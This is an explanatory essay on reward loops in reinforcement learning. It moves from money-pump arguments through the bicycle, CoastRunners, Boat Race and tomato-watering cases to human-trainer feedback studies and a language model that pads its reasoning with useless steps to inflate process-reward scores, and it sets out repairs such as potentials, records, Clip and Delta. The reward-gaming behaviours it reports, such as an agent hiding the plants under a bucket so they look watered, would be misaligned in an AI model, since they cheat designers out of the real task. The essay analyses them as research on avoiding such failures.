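Philosophers use a similar loop to argue that some preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic holds A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and then $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

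Economists test for money pumps by adding up the gains around a cycle of purchases, much as one tests a reward function for positive loops. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) applies this test to records of a consumer's purchases and the prices paid. Suppose someone buys five loaves when bread costs $3 and two when it costs $1. A trader could sell this person three loaves at $3 and buy them back at $1, for a profit of $6. If no cycle of purchases allows such a profit, then all the purchases can be explained by a utility function that adds the value of the goods to the money left over. This parallels the earlier result that a reward function without positive loops has a matching potential.

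A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. If three people rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example with these proportions. Each comparison has log odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and no single score per answer can fit all three comparisons. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are equal, so an agent that earns the difference in score for each revision can't profit by revising in circles. If it earned the log odds instead, it could change answer 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 back to 1, and gain about 2.08 each time.

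In the comparison with money pumps, the reinforcement learning agent corresponds to the dean, because it gains by going round the corridor's loop, as the dean does with each round of trades. The reward function corresponds to the academic's preferences, because it makes the round trip profitable.

This difference matters when the agent can plan ahead. Gustafsson points out that an academic who knows all three offers in advance can avoid ending up with A and less money. The academic would accept the last trade, so it is better to refuse the second and keep C. In the corridor, planning ahead has the opposite effect. At γ = 0 the agent in cell 1 enters the goal for an immediate reward of 11, while at γ = 0.96 it looks further ahead and circles.

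Gustafsson's version of the money pump also works on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to let the academic pay to keep A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if the academic refuses again, C. An academic who had refused the first two offers would take C. Knowing this, the academic would take B at the second offer, so the first offer is effectively a choice between B and paying for A. If the payment is small enough, the academic prefers to pay, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

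One objection to comparing the two kinds of loop is that an agent collecting reward loses nothing by its own measure. Even someone who pays to go in a circle may be getting what they want. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. The money is wasted if the traveller cares only about which city they are in, but not if they wanted the trip. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* similarly argues that an agent can rationally pay for an endless cycle if it likes the resulting history. The return also measures whole histories, so an agent that maximises it by circling makes no mistake by that measure.

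The designer bears the loss. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball but has an AI system that values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys one for $15. The system's preferences may be consistent, but the system and its owner could have done better as a pair. In the corridor, a designer who only wants the agent to be at the goal gains nothing from the extra rounds, and if the agent circles forever, it never reaches the goal. Grace notes that such conflicts give people a reason to change the system.

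Whether a positive loop is a mistake therefore depends on what the designer prefers, and designers sometimes care about more than the final state. Ngo's example is wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the last year may not show whether anyone read the book in earlier years. A reward based only on the first and last states could be the same whether or not the goal was met, unless the state included a record of the readers.

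## Loops under hand-written rewards

Between 1998 and 2017, researchers reported four cases in which an agent with a hand-written reward learned to circle or go back and forth instead of doing what its designers wanted. The loops look alike, but they don't all have the same cause, and a repair that works for one can fail for another.

### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that while learning to balance, the agent received five measurements at each time step: the bicycle's lean, the first and second derivatives of the lean, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It then chose how hard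 to twist the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling, after which the bicycle started again from the same spot. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling gives the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular. For the second task, the researchers therefore rewarded it for riding toward the goal, but they did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that their reward function rewarded this.

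How much an agent earns by riding in circles depends on the exact reward. Suppose it earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Half of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings it 40 metres closer, and the other half takes it 40 metres away, so it earns 40 for a lap of about 126 metres. With a radius of 50 metres, it earns 100 for a lap of about 314 metres. In both cases, it earns about 0.32 per metre ridden.

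Riding straight at the goal would earn 1 per metre, about three times as much. An agent that maximised this reward would leave the starting point, and would circle only near the goal, if at all, to put off the end of the episode. So the reward function doesn't fully explain the circles around the start, and the agent probably also hadn't yet learned to do better. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe the agent as "distracted", which seems about right, since it could collect reward without learning to hold a course.

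A small penalty for every move may not stop the circling. In a simplified version that Klassen works through, each move carries a penalty of 1 and moving toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, so the agent still gains 1 from each two-move round trip.

The repair is the same as in the corridor, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Without discounting, the agent then loses 1 unit of reward for each metre it moves away from the goal, so a full circle gives no net reward.

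The penalty for riding away from the goal has to match the distance lost, not just the direction. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 per metre for riding in any direction within 90 degrees of the goal, and a penalty of 1 per metre for any other direction. Retracing a stretch cancels its reward, so the rule is anticommutative. But if the agent zigzags, riding 58 metres at 80 degrees to the left of the goal direction and then 58 metres at 80 degrees to the right, it earns 116 and gets only about 20 metres closer. Riding straight back incurs a penalty of about 20, so the loop earns about 96. As on the ring of cells, the reward is anticommutative but not path-independent, though here there is no wall to go around.

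Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences of potentials. One of their examples is a soccer-playing robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, but did not penalize it for losing contact. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

If a touch counts when contact begins, rewarding each touch favours poor ball control. A robot that keeps the ball at its feet all the way up the field gets one touch, while a robot that bumps into the ball on every second move gets 50 touches in 100 moves. One repair is to use a potential that is 1 while the robot has possession and 0 otherwise. The robot then earns 1 for winning the ball and loses 1 for losing it.

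The designers could instead record who last had the ball and reward only the first touch after an opponent's. That would stop the vibrating, but it would leave a longer loop in which the robot gives the ball away and wins it back. The potential rules out this loop too, because the penalty for giving the ball away equals the reward for winning it.

### A boat that scored by not finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The player earns points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progressing around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

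The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It steered in a large circle, timed so that it reached each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

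Unlike the bicycle's circles, this loop earned more reward than the intended behaviour, so a more capable learner would have had no reason to leave the lagoon.

A boat can't undo a hit, but the target can come back, and the agent lost no reward when this happened. If the state includes which targets are standing, and the reward is the change in a potential equal to minus their number, then hitting a target gives a reward of 1 and its return gives −1. A circle of the lagoon that begins and ends with the same targets standing gives a total reward of zero, however well the agent times it.

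DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This makes sense if finishing the race is the task and the points are an extra, but OpenAI's agent was trained to maximise the points. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the reward it is added to, even if the designers dislike that policy. If they had kept the points and added a difference of potentials for progress along the course, circling would have remained the best policy. To change that, they would have had to change how points were awarded.

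A bonus for finishing is a simpler change. On a scale where a typical human score is 100, the agent averaged 120, so a bonus of a little over 20 would have made ordinary human play worth more than the loop. This assumes the agent has a fixed amount of time. If it can stay in the lagoon longer, the loop is worth more and the bonus has to be larger.

OpenAI suggests other remedies, which it had not yet tried on this game. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thinks that very little feedback might have been enough. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer what such games usually reward. But OpenAI notes that an agent trained on many racing games where leaving the road does little harm might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

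### The same problem on eight cells

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the CoastRunners problem into a task small enough to check by hand. Their Boat Race has a ring of eight cells around a wall, and the agent starts in a corner. The four cells between the corners have arrows pointing clockwise, and the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters one of them in the direction of the arrow. It loses 1 point on every move, and the episode lasts 100 moves. The researchers want the agent to circle the track clockwise as fast as possible. They measure this with a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion.

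A clockwise lap takes eight moves, at −1 each, and passes four arrows, at +3 each, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. The agent can also enter an arrow cell from the correct side, step back to the corner and enter it again. Each round trip earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two moves. Over 100 moves, both behaviours earn 50, but the back-and-forth makes no progress around the track.

The two earn the same reward on every move, alternating 2 and −1 from the first move, so their returns are equal under any discount factor. Changing the penalty per move doesn't make their returns differ either, because every episode has 100 moves and the penalty applies to each one whatever the agent does.

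An agent may go back and forth rather than around, even though the reward is the same, partly because most of the best fixed policies lead to it. From a corner, the best move is always clockwise onto the next arrow. From an arrow, stepping forward and stepping back both give a reward of −1, and both lead to a corner from which the agent can earn 2. A fixed policy can therefore use either direction at each of the four arrows, which gives 16 equally good policies. Only one of them, stepping forward at every arrow, completes laps. Under the other 15, the agent eventually reaches an arrow where it steps back, and it goes back and forth there for the rest of the episode.

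Leike and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million moves each. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. With both algorithms, the agents learned to earn a high reward by going back and forth, and did poorly on the hidden score. Getting them to maximise the visible reward took a good deal of tuning, but the researchers don't blame the algorithms or their settings for the low hidden scores, because neither algorithm received any information that laps were better.

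The paper discusses whether such a test is fair, since nothing tells the agent that going back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than racing. It argues that designers will make mistakes like this one and would want an agent to follow the spirit of a reward rather than the letter. It mentions one method that accepts a good-enough level of reward and then chooses partly at random, which limits the damage when the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of states. That method wouldn't do much here, because all four arrows have the fault and a random choice among the 16 best rules would produce laps only one time in 16.

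Researchers still use the Boat Race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the arrow reward finds the back-and-forth loop by itself. Another experiment required ten well-behaved agents as starting points, so the researchers trained those on the hidden score instead, in episodes of up to 200 moves.

Other recent work gives the task to language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the grid in a written prompt with a map, the reward of 3, the penalty of 1 and an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. The prompt deliberately doesn't mention safety, and it doesn't ask for laps, although the name "Boat Race" is a hint. Both kinds of behaviour earn 10 in 20 steps, so a model that calculates the totals correctly still has to guess what the designer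 wants. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also includes the Boat Race in its tests of language models, and describes the challenge as aligning the reward with the intended objective.

### Repairing the Boat Race

Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-shaped. This explains why the agent can gain reward by going back and forth. Replacing the reward with a difference of potentials that depends only on the agent's cell would be the wrong fix, though, because the designers want the agent to complete laps, and every lap would then earn zero before the penalties for moving.

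For example, suppose the potential is 0 at the starting corner and rises by 3 at each arrow, reaching 12 at the last one. It has to fall back to 0 when the agent completes the lap. The best plan is then to take one step the wrong way, from the start onto the last arrow, and push against the wall for the other 99 moves. This earns 12 − 100 = −88.

The Boat Race needs a reward that is anticommutative but not path independent, like the reward for the guard robot that patrols a ring. If the agent receives an extra penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow, it loses 2 by moving onto an arrow and back but still gains 4 from a clockwise lap. This rule requires no memory, because it depends only on the cell the agent leaves and the cell it enters.

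Another option is to record which arrows the agent has already collected. The table compares the possible rules. The totals cover 100 moves from the starting corner and include the penalties for moving.

| Rule for the arrows | Clockwise laps | Back and forth at the first arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for every clockwise entry (original) | 50 | 50 |
| The same, but backing off an arrow costs an extra 3 | 50 | −100 |
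| 3 for the first clockwise entry of each arrow only | −88 | −97 |
| 3 for a clockwise entry if the arrow is next in order | 50 | −97 |

Rewarding each arrow only once stops the agent from going back and forth, but leaves it nothing to earn after the fourth arrow. This rule suits a one-lap race that ends at the finish line. In a race with no fixed number of laps, the arrows have to become available again, and the order matters. If the agent can collect an arrow again only after passing the other three, the shortest way to earn more reward is to complete the lap.

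### Keeping a record of what the agent has collected

Recording which items the agent has collected prevents reward loops, just as a one-way road does. Once the agent has collected an item, it can't return to a state in which it hasn't, so no loop can contain the reward for collecting it. Ng and colleagues' flag task included such a record. CoastRunners could be fixed in the same way by rewarding each target only once. The boat could then get only three rewards in the lagoon and would have to go elsewhere for more.

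Recording which items the agent has collected increases the number of states. If the agent can collect four arrows in any order, there are 16 sets of collected arrows, so the eight cells of the Boat Race become up to 128 states. With 20 targets, there are more than a million sets. If the agent has to collect the items in a fixed order, it only needs to track which one is next. The Boat Race then has 32 states, and a 20-target task has about 20 times as many states as it would without the record. This is a good reason to use ordered checkpoints in tasks with a natural order, such as races.

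The agent also needs to see the record. If it sees only its own cell, the same move will sometimes earn 3 and sometimes nothing, for no reason it can observe. A learner that keeps one value estimate for each move will then average the two cases.

Rewarding each item only once prevents loops, but unlike a potential, it can still change the agent's route. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a target worth 5 adds four moves to the route to the finish. The agent takes the detour because it gains 1 overall. If the 5 came from a potential that returned to zero at the finish, the agent would lose the 5 there, so it would skip the detour. The one-time reward is better if the designer wants the agent to reach the target, and the potential is better if the target is only a guide.

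For the bicycle, the potential makes circling worthless using only the current distance to the goal, and it also gives the agent an immediate signal when it moves away. The designer could instead store the shortest distance reached so far and reward only improvements on it. That would also stop circling from earning reward after the first approach, but keeping the record would be clumsy and unnecessary.

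Sometimes a designer has useful advice that doesn't take the form of a potential. Behboudian and colleagues use a 20×20 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and earns 1 for reaching the bottom right. The advice gives 1 whenever the agent chooses to move right or down. If the designer added this to the reward, the direct route would earn 38 from the advice and 1 from the goal. But the advice rewards the chosen action even when the agent doesn't move, so the agent could collect 10,000 by going right to the wall and pushing against it until the episode reached its 10,000-move limit.

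An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, is meant to avoid this by learning a potential from the advice during training. Its inventors claimed that it leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues show that the claim is false and derive a correction, but with the correction, good advice no longer speeds up learning. They instead propose biasing the agent's choice of actions toward the advice early in training and gradually reducing the bias to zero. In their experiments, agents trained this way learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. Any loop that the bias encourages should disappear as the bias fades.

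Potentials and records both rely on the reward function measuring the right thing. In another task from Leike and colleagues, the agent should water tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. The agent can walk into a cell with a bucket, which goes over its head and makes all the plants look watered. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to use the bucket. Staying in that cell is a one-move loop that earns the maximum reward at every step.

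Rewarding changes in the number of plants that look watered would stop the repeated reward, but it wouldn't get the plants watered. If five plants look dry when the agent enters the bucket cell, it gets a reward of 5, and it loses reward only if it comes out and sees dry plants again. A record of which plants have been watered would fail in the same way, because every plant would count as watered while the agent had the bucket on.

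## Loops when each step is scored as good or bad

A designer who can't write a reward rule for a task can often still tell a good step from a bad one. A person or a trained model can then provide the reward by marking each step as good or bad. If the learning algorithm treats these marks as ordinary reward, it searches for behaviour that makes their sum large.

If a right move earns a and a wrong move loses b, a loop with m right moves and n wrong ones earns m·a − n·b, which is positive whenever m/n is greater than b/a. In a corridor, every loop has as many right moves as wrong ones, so the judge can prevent a positive total by making b at least as large as a. On other maps, one wrong move can undo several right ones. If an agent climbs ten rungs of a ladder and then jumps off, the penalty for jumping has to be at least ten times the reward for climbing a rung. A judge who considers each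 move separately has no obvious reason to choose a penalty that large.

### People who train agents by pressing keys

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and connect it to human trainers' tendency to give more positive reward than negative. They analyzed earlier experiments in which 46 people trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Over the whole session, 45 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

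The hill task, known as mountain car, requires the agent to drive back and forth between two hills until it reaches the top of one. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. A model learned from each trainer's key presses to predict the reward that trainer would give for any action in any state. Knox and Stone used each of 19 such models, one per trainer, as the reward function for a new agent. They trained the agents for 4,000 episodes at discount factors from 0 to 1, and cut off each episode after 400 moves.

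At γ = 1, the car never reached the hilltop in the final 500 episodes with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each repeated a circuit. Agents often did well early in training and then got much worse as they learned to collect more reward. With every model, the agent received more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learning algorithm was working as intended.

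These trainers had worked with agents that used γ = 0, and they might have given different marks to an agent that planned ahead. To test this, Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent that used the discount factor under study. The task was a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route from the start to the goal took 19 moves. A session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

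The 42 trainers were split among five discount factors (γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1), with seven to ten people at each. Success fell steadily as γ rose. More agents reached the goal all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The groups are too small to show a difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained a positive loop. The seven without one all came from groups with γ of 0.7 or higher. All ten models in the γ = 0 group had a positive loop, even though this group was the most successful. The loops did no harm there because the agent maximized only the next mark.

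Trainers seem to have noticed that something was wrong at higher discount factors. Those who succeeded at these discount factors gave less praise relative to punishment, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive loop.

If every score is negative, no loop can yield a positive total reward, and the agent learns to finish as soon as possible. Knox and Stone reject this solution because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good. If the task can also end in a crash, the agent may learn to crash quickly rather than make a long trip to the goal, like the agent that dropped through the trapdoor in the corridor.

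### Continuing after the goal

In a longer article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone tried removing the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and could keep collecting marks, so reaching the goal no longer cut off its future reward.

Making the task continuing also makes a general excess of praise harmless. If a trainer adds the same amount b to every mark, the discounted return rises by b/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the extra praise favours longer episodes. A loop can still have the highest return in the continuing version, but roughly speaking, its average reward per move has to be higher than that of a full trip to the goal and back to the start.

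With 20 to 23 trainers for each discount factor, agents in the continuing grid did about equally well at every γ below 1. This let Knox and Stone test what an agent gains from planning ahead. They started the agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably from each of ten cells outside the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. An agent with γ = 0 can learn the right move in each familiar cell without learning where those moves are supposed to lead.

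The continuing version worked well partly because the grid was small enough for the program to update its value estimate for every cell about 40 times between moves. In larger tasks, algorithms usually concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested such an algorithm on the same grid at γ = 0.99, and the median number of moves before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Their explanation is that all value estimates started at 0 and most marks were positive, so the cells the agent had already visited had higher estimates than the ones it hadn't. The agent stayed near the visited cells, so the trainer had no chance to mark moves closer to the goal.

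Mountain car also remained difficult. Making the task continuing improved results at every γ from 0.3 up, but performance still fell above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. Another grid experiment added a pit that sent the agent back to the start. The thorough planner again did best in the continuing version, but in the episodic version it did worse than the algorithm that updated mainly nearby cells, perhaps because that weaker planner was less likely to find the positive loops.

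Knox and Stone recommend a low γ for current applications, and continuing tasks with a higher γ for research into more capable agents.

### A dog on a garden path

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to find out why people create these loops. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden, on a map of nine tiles. The table lists the dog's move from each tile in a six-move loop that begins and ends at the start.

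| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Path: 3 → | Path: 4 ↓ | House |
| Middle | Path: 2 ↑ | Garden: 5 ↓ | Garden |
| Bottom | Start: 1 ↑ | Garden: 6 ← | Garden |

The dog's first three moves follow the path toward the house. It then turns into the garden (move 4), walks farther through it (move 5), and leaves it at the start (move 6). A teacher who judges each move separately would praise moves 1, 2, 3 and 6 and punish moves 4 and 5. By the earlier formula, the loop gives a positive total reward unless each punishment is at least twice as large as each piece of praise.

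In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the map. They responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5. Because each person scored every move, the researchers could calculate the total reward for any loop. The six-move loop had a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was 1.20.

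Ho and colleagues found two common styles of teaching, each used by 17 people. The first group praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The second praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. The second style creates a simpler loop, since the dog can pace between two path tiles and receive praise on every move. Only one person's feedback would have suited a dog that tried to maximise its total reward.

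Most participants did think that dogs care about such totals. If the teacher uses only scolding and praise, the loop gives a dog two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise. About nine in ten participants said a dog would prefer that to nothing at all. They apparently didn't consider this when they marked individual moves.

The second experiment tested whether people would correct a loop if they saw a dog using it. Each of 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, but none of the participants said it was completely unresponsive to their feedback. The dog improved during the first five days, walked straight to the house on days 6 and 7, and made the six-move loop on day 8. The loop earned a positive total from 24 of the 37 people, with an average of 0.67.

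### What praise means

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise mainly to communicate. On this view, a teacher gives a dog a treat to tell it that it has just done the right thing, and expects the dog to want to do the right thing rather than to collect as many treats as possible. Such a teacher has no reason to add up the marks around a loop.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason to think that people treat praise this way. It describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After graduating, the student keeps writing clearly even though the praise has stopped. A learner that only maximised praise would have no reason to continue, but the student has taken the praise as information about what good writing is.

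Positive loops don't seem to depend on whether feedback is physical or verbal. This addresses an objection to the first dog experiment, that treats and shocks might seem like incentives while praise and scolding seem like messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and two separate scales, one with only physical feedback, such as shocks, rubs and biscuits, and the other with only praise and scolding. At least one positive loop appeared in the marks of 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

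Ho and colleagues also tested whether people stop rewarding the loop after a dog has learned the task. In this version, the dog walked straight to the house for seven days in a row before making the loop on day 12. The average total for the loop was then only 0.19, not significantly different from zero. This is weaker evidence for the communication view, because a teacher managing the dog's incentives would also reduce praise over time. Ho and colleagues reply that such a teacher could easily have made the loop lose reward. On day 12, people were still giving about 0.43 for each correct move along the path, and other loops may still have had positive totals.

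These results show fairly clearly that people don't score steps the way a reward-maximising learner would need. They leave it less clear what people intend, because someone who wanted to provide incentives but never thought about loops could give much the same scores. A third set of experiments addresses this by having people train learners that respond to their feedback, including some that try to maximise it. Ho and colleagues report the same strong bias toward communication across all three sets.

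### Learning from marks without adding them up

The simplest response is to use γ = 0, as TAMER does. This earlier method by Knox and Stone predicts the score for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the garden loop, the dog on the top middle tile would compare praise for entering the house with punishment for entering the garden. Praise available later in the loop would not affect its choice.

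Researchers who trained agents with human feedback were using unusually low discount factors before anyone had explained why. Knox and Stone list values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in earlier work. One project used 0.99, but each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later counted for 13% as much as an immediate one.

Another approach is to treat each mark as evidence about what the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that begins with a set of possible target policies and updates their probabilities after each mark:

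P(π* | marks) ∝ P(π*) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) · P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) · …

Here π* is a possible target policy, and f₁ is the teacher's response to action a₁ in state s₁. For example, suppose one of two actions is right, and the learner starts out thinking each is equally likely to be. It assumes the teacher praises right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If the teacher praises the first action once, the probability that it is right rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. Praising it a second time raises the probability to 95%, and a third time to 99%. More praise can only make the learner slightly more certain, so the learner has no reason to go round a loop to get it.

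Neither method helps when the marks themselves are misleading. If a teacher praises every step onto the path, a learner with γ = 0 would value walking toward the house and walking away from it equally. A learner that takes praise as a sign of correctness would treat both directions as correct.

COACH, an algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, interprets marks in a third way, as estimates of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same state. A positive mark makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative mark makes it less likely. In the garden loop, the two punished moves become less likely no matter how much praise follows them. A learner that maximises total reward would make both punished moves to get the praise.

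The advantage has a close connection to potentials. If each action has one certain result, then

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the task's own reward and V(s) is the return the learner would get from s if it continued with its current behaviour. This is the task's reward plus a shaping reward with V as the potential. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, adding up these advantages would therefore be safe, provided they were exact and all referred to the same behaviour.

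The advantages of a learner's actions change as its behaviour changes during training. In a corridor where each move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, V is minus the distance to the goal for an agent that already walks straight there. A step toward the goal then has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2. For a beginner that moves at random, a step toward the goal has a positive advantage because it is better than what the agent usually does. A teacher whose marks matched these advantages would praise a beginner's steps toward the goal and gradually stop as the agent improved.

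People in the dog experiments reduced their praise but didn't stop giving it. An algorithm that stores early praise as a permanent reward makes this worse, because it keeps counting praise that was appropriate only for a beginner.

### Language models scored at every reasoning step

Developers often train language models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. For a long solution, this gives the model little information about which steps were good. A process reward model, a second model that scores each step, can provide more.

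Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the reward for a correct answer and found that the language model learned to write many short, useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, one trained model began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji. These scored about 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the total still reached 146. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had at least 146 steps.

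The scoring model correctly gave the later steps low scores, but those scores were still positive. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5, so 34 useless steps scored at 0.15 each would total slightly more.

Steps that do nothing can score well partly because of how the researchers trained the scoring model. They had a language model complete the solution from each step eight times, and they labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Repeating an earlier step usually doesn't prevent the model from finding the answer, so the repeated step can still count as correct. The score mainly reflects whether the solution is in a promising position, so adding up the scores rewards the model for staying in that position, much like the misplaced reward for the stepping stone in Marklund and colleagues' example.

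Gao and colleagues confirmed this by editing finished solutions. Adding steps such as "Step done", or repeating a step from the middle, raised the total score far above that of the original solution. Subtracting a constant from each step's score did not solve the problem, since useless steps still raise the total if they score more than the constant, as with the step penalties in the corridor. Dividing the total by the number of steps did not solve it either, because a model can raise the average by repeating a sentence that scores above it.

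### Repeated text is not a repeated state

A language model's state consists of the problem and everything it has written so far. Each step makes this text longer, so repeating a step doesn't return the model to an earlier state in the strict sense. The possible solutions form a tree with one-way branches and no loops. Any reward on this tree is path independent, and one possible potential is the total score collected so far.

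As with a lap count, the loop disappears from the map, but repeating a behaviour still earns reward. To find this flaw, the designer has to look at a simpler state, such as how much of the problem the model has solved. A repeated step earns a positive score without changing that state, so it forms a one-move loop with positive reward on the simpler map.

A loop check such as Bellman–Ford would find nothing if it used the full text as the state. But the full text also shows the scoring model what the language model has already written, so a better scoring model could recognise a repeated step and give it no reward. The reward in the original corridor had no such record. Developers also limit the length of the language model's output, which works like a time limit, so the language model can't go on forever. But it may use up the whole limit without giving an answer.

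### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a useless step that scores 0.15 gets −0.65. No step can get more than zero, so repeating steps can't raise the total reward.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. For example, if the first four steps of a five-step solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. If the model repeats the second step ten more times and each repetition scores 0.8, each adds 0 and the total remains 0.9.

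The rewards telescope, as they do with a potential, but the subtraction goes in the opposite direction. The rewards from any step onward therefore add up to that step's score. In the example, the rewards from the third step onward add up to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

This matters because the training algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the correctness of the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. In effect, the algorithm uses γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the answer. The discount factor for the step scores resembles the low ones that Knox and Stone recommend for learning from human trainers.

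Delta limits what the model can gain from useless steps but doesn't eliminate it. If the answer is equally likely to be correct either way, a useless step with a score of 0.15 still receives 0.15 more credit than going straight to the last step. Applying Clip first turns this small gain into a loss, which is a good reason to combine the two.

The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In these tests, the model always chose the most probable next piece of text.

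| Reward during training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.4 |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got even worse later. The repairs clearly prevented this collapse, but the evidence that step scores improve results is much weaker. Across six models, using step scores with both repairs changed the result on MATH by between −0.4 and 0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were somewhat larger when the models generated text partly at random.

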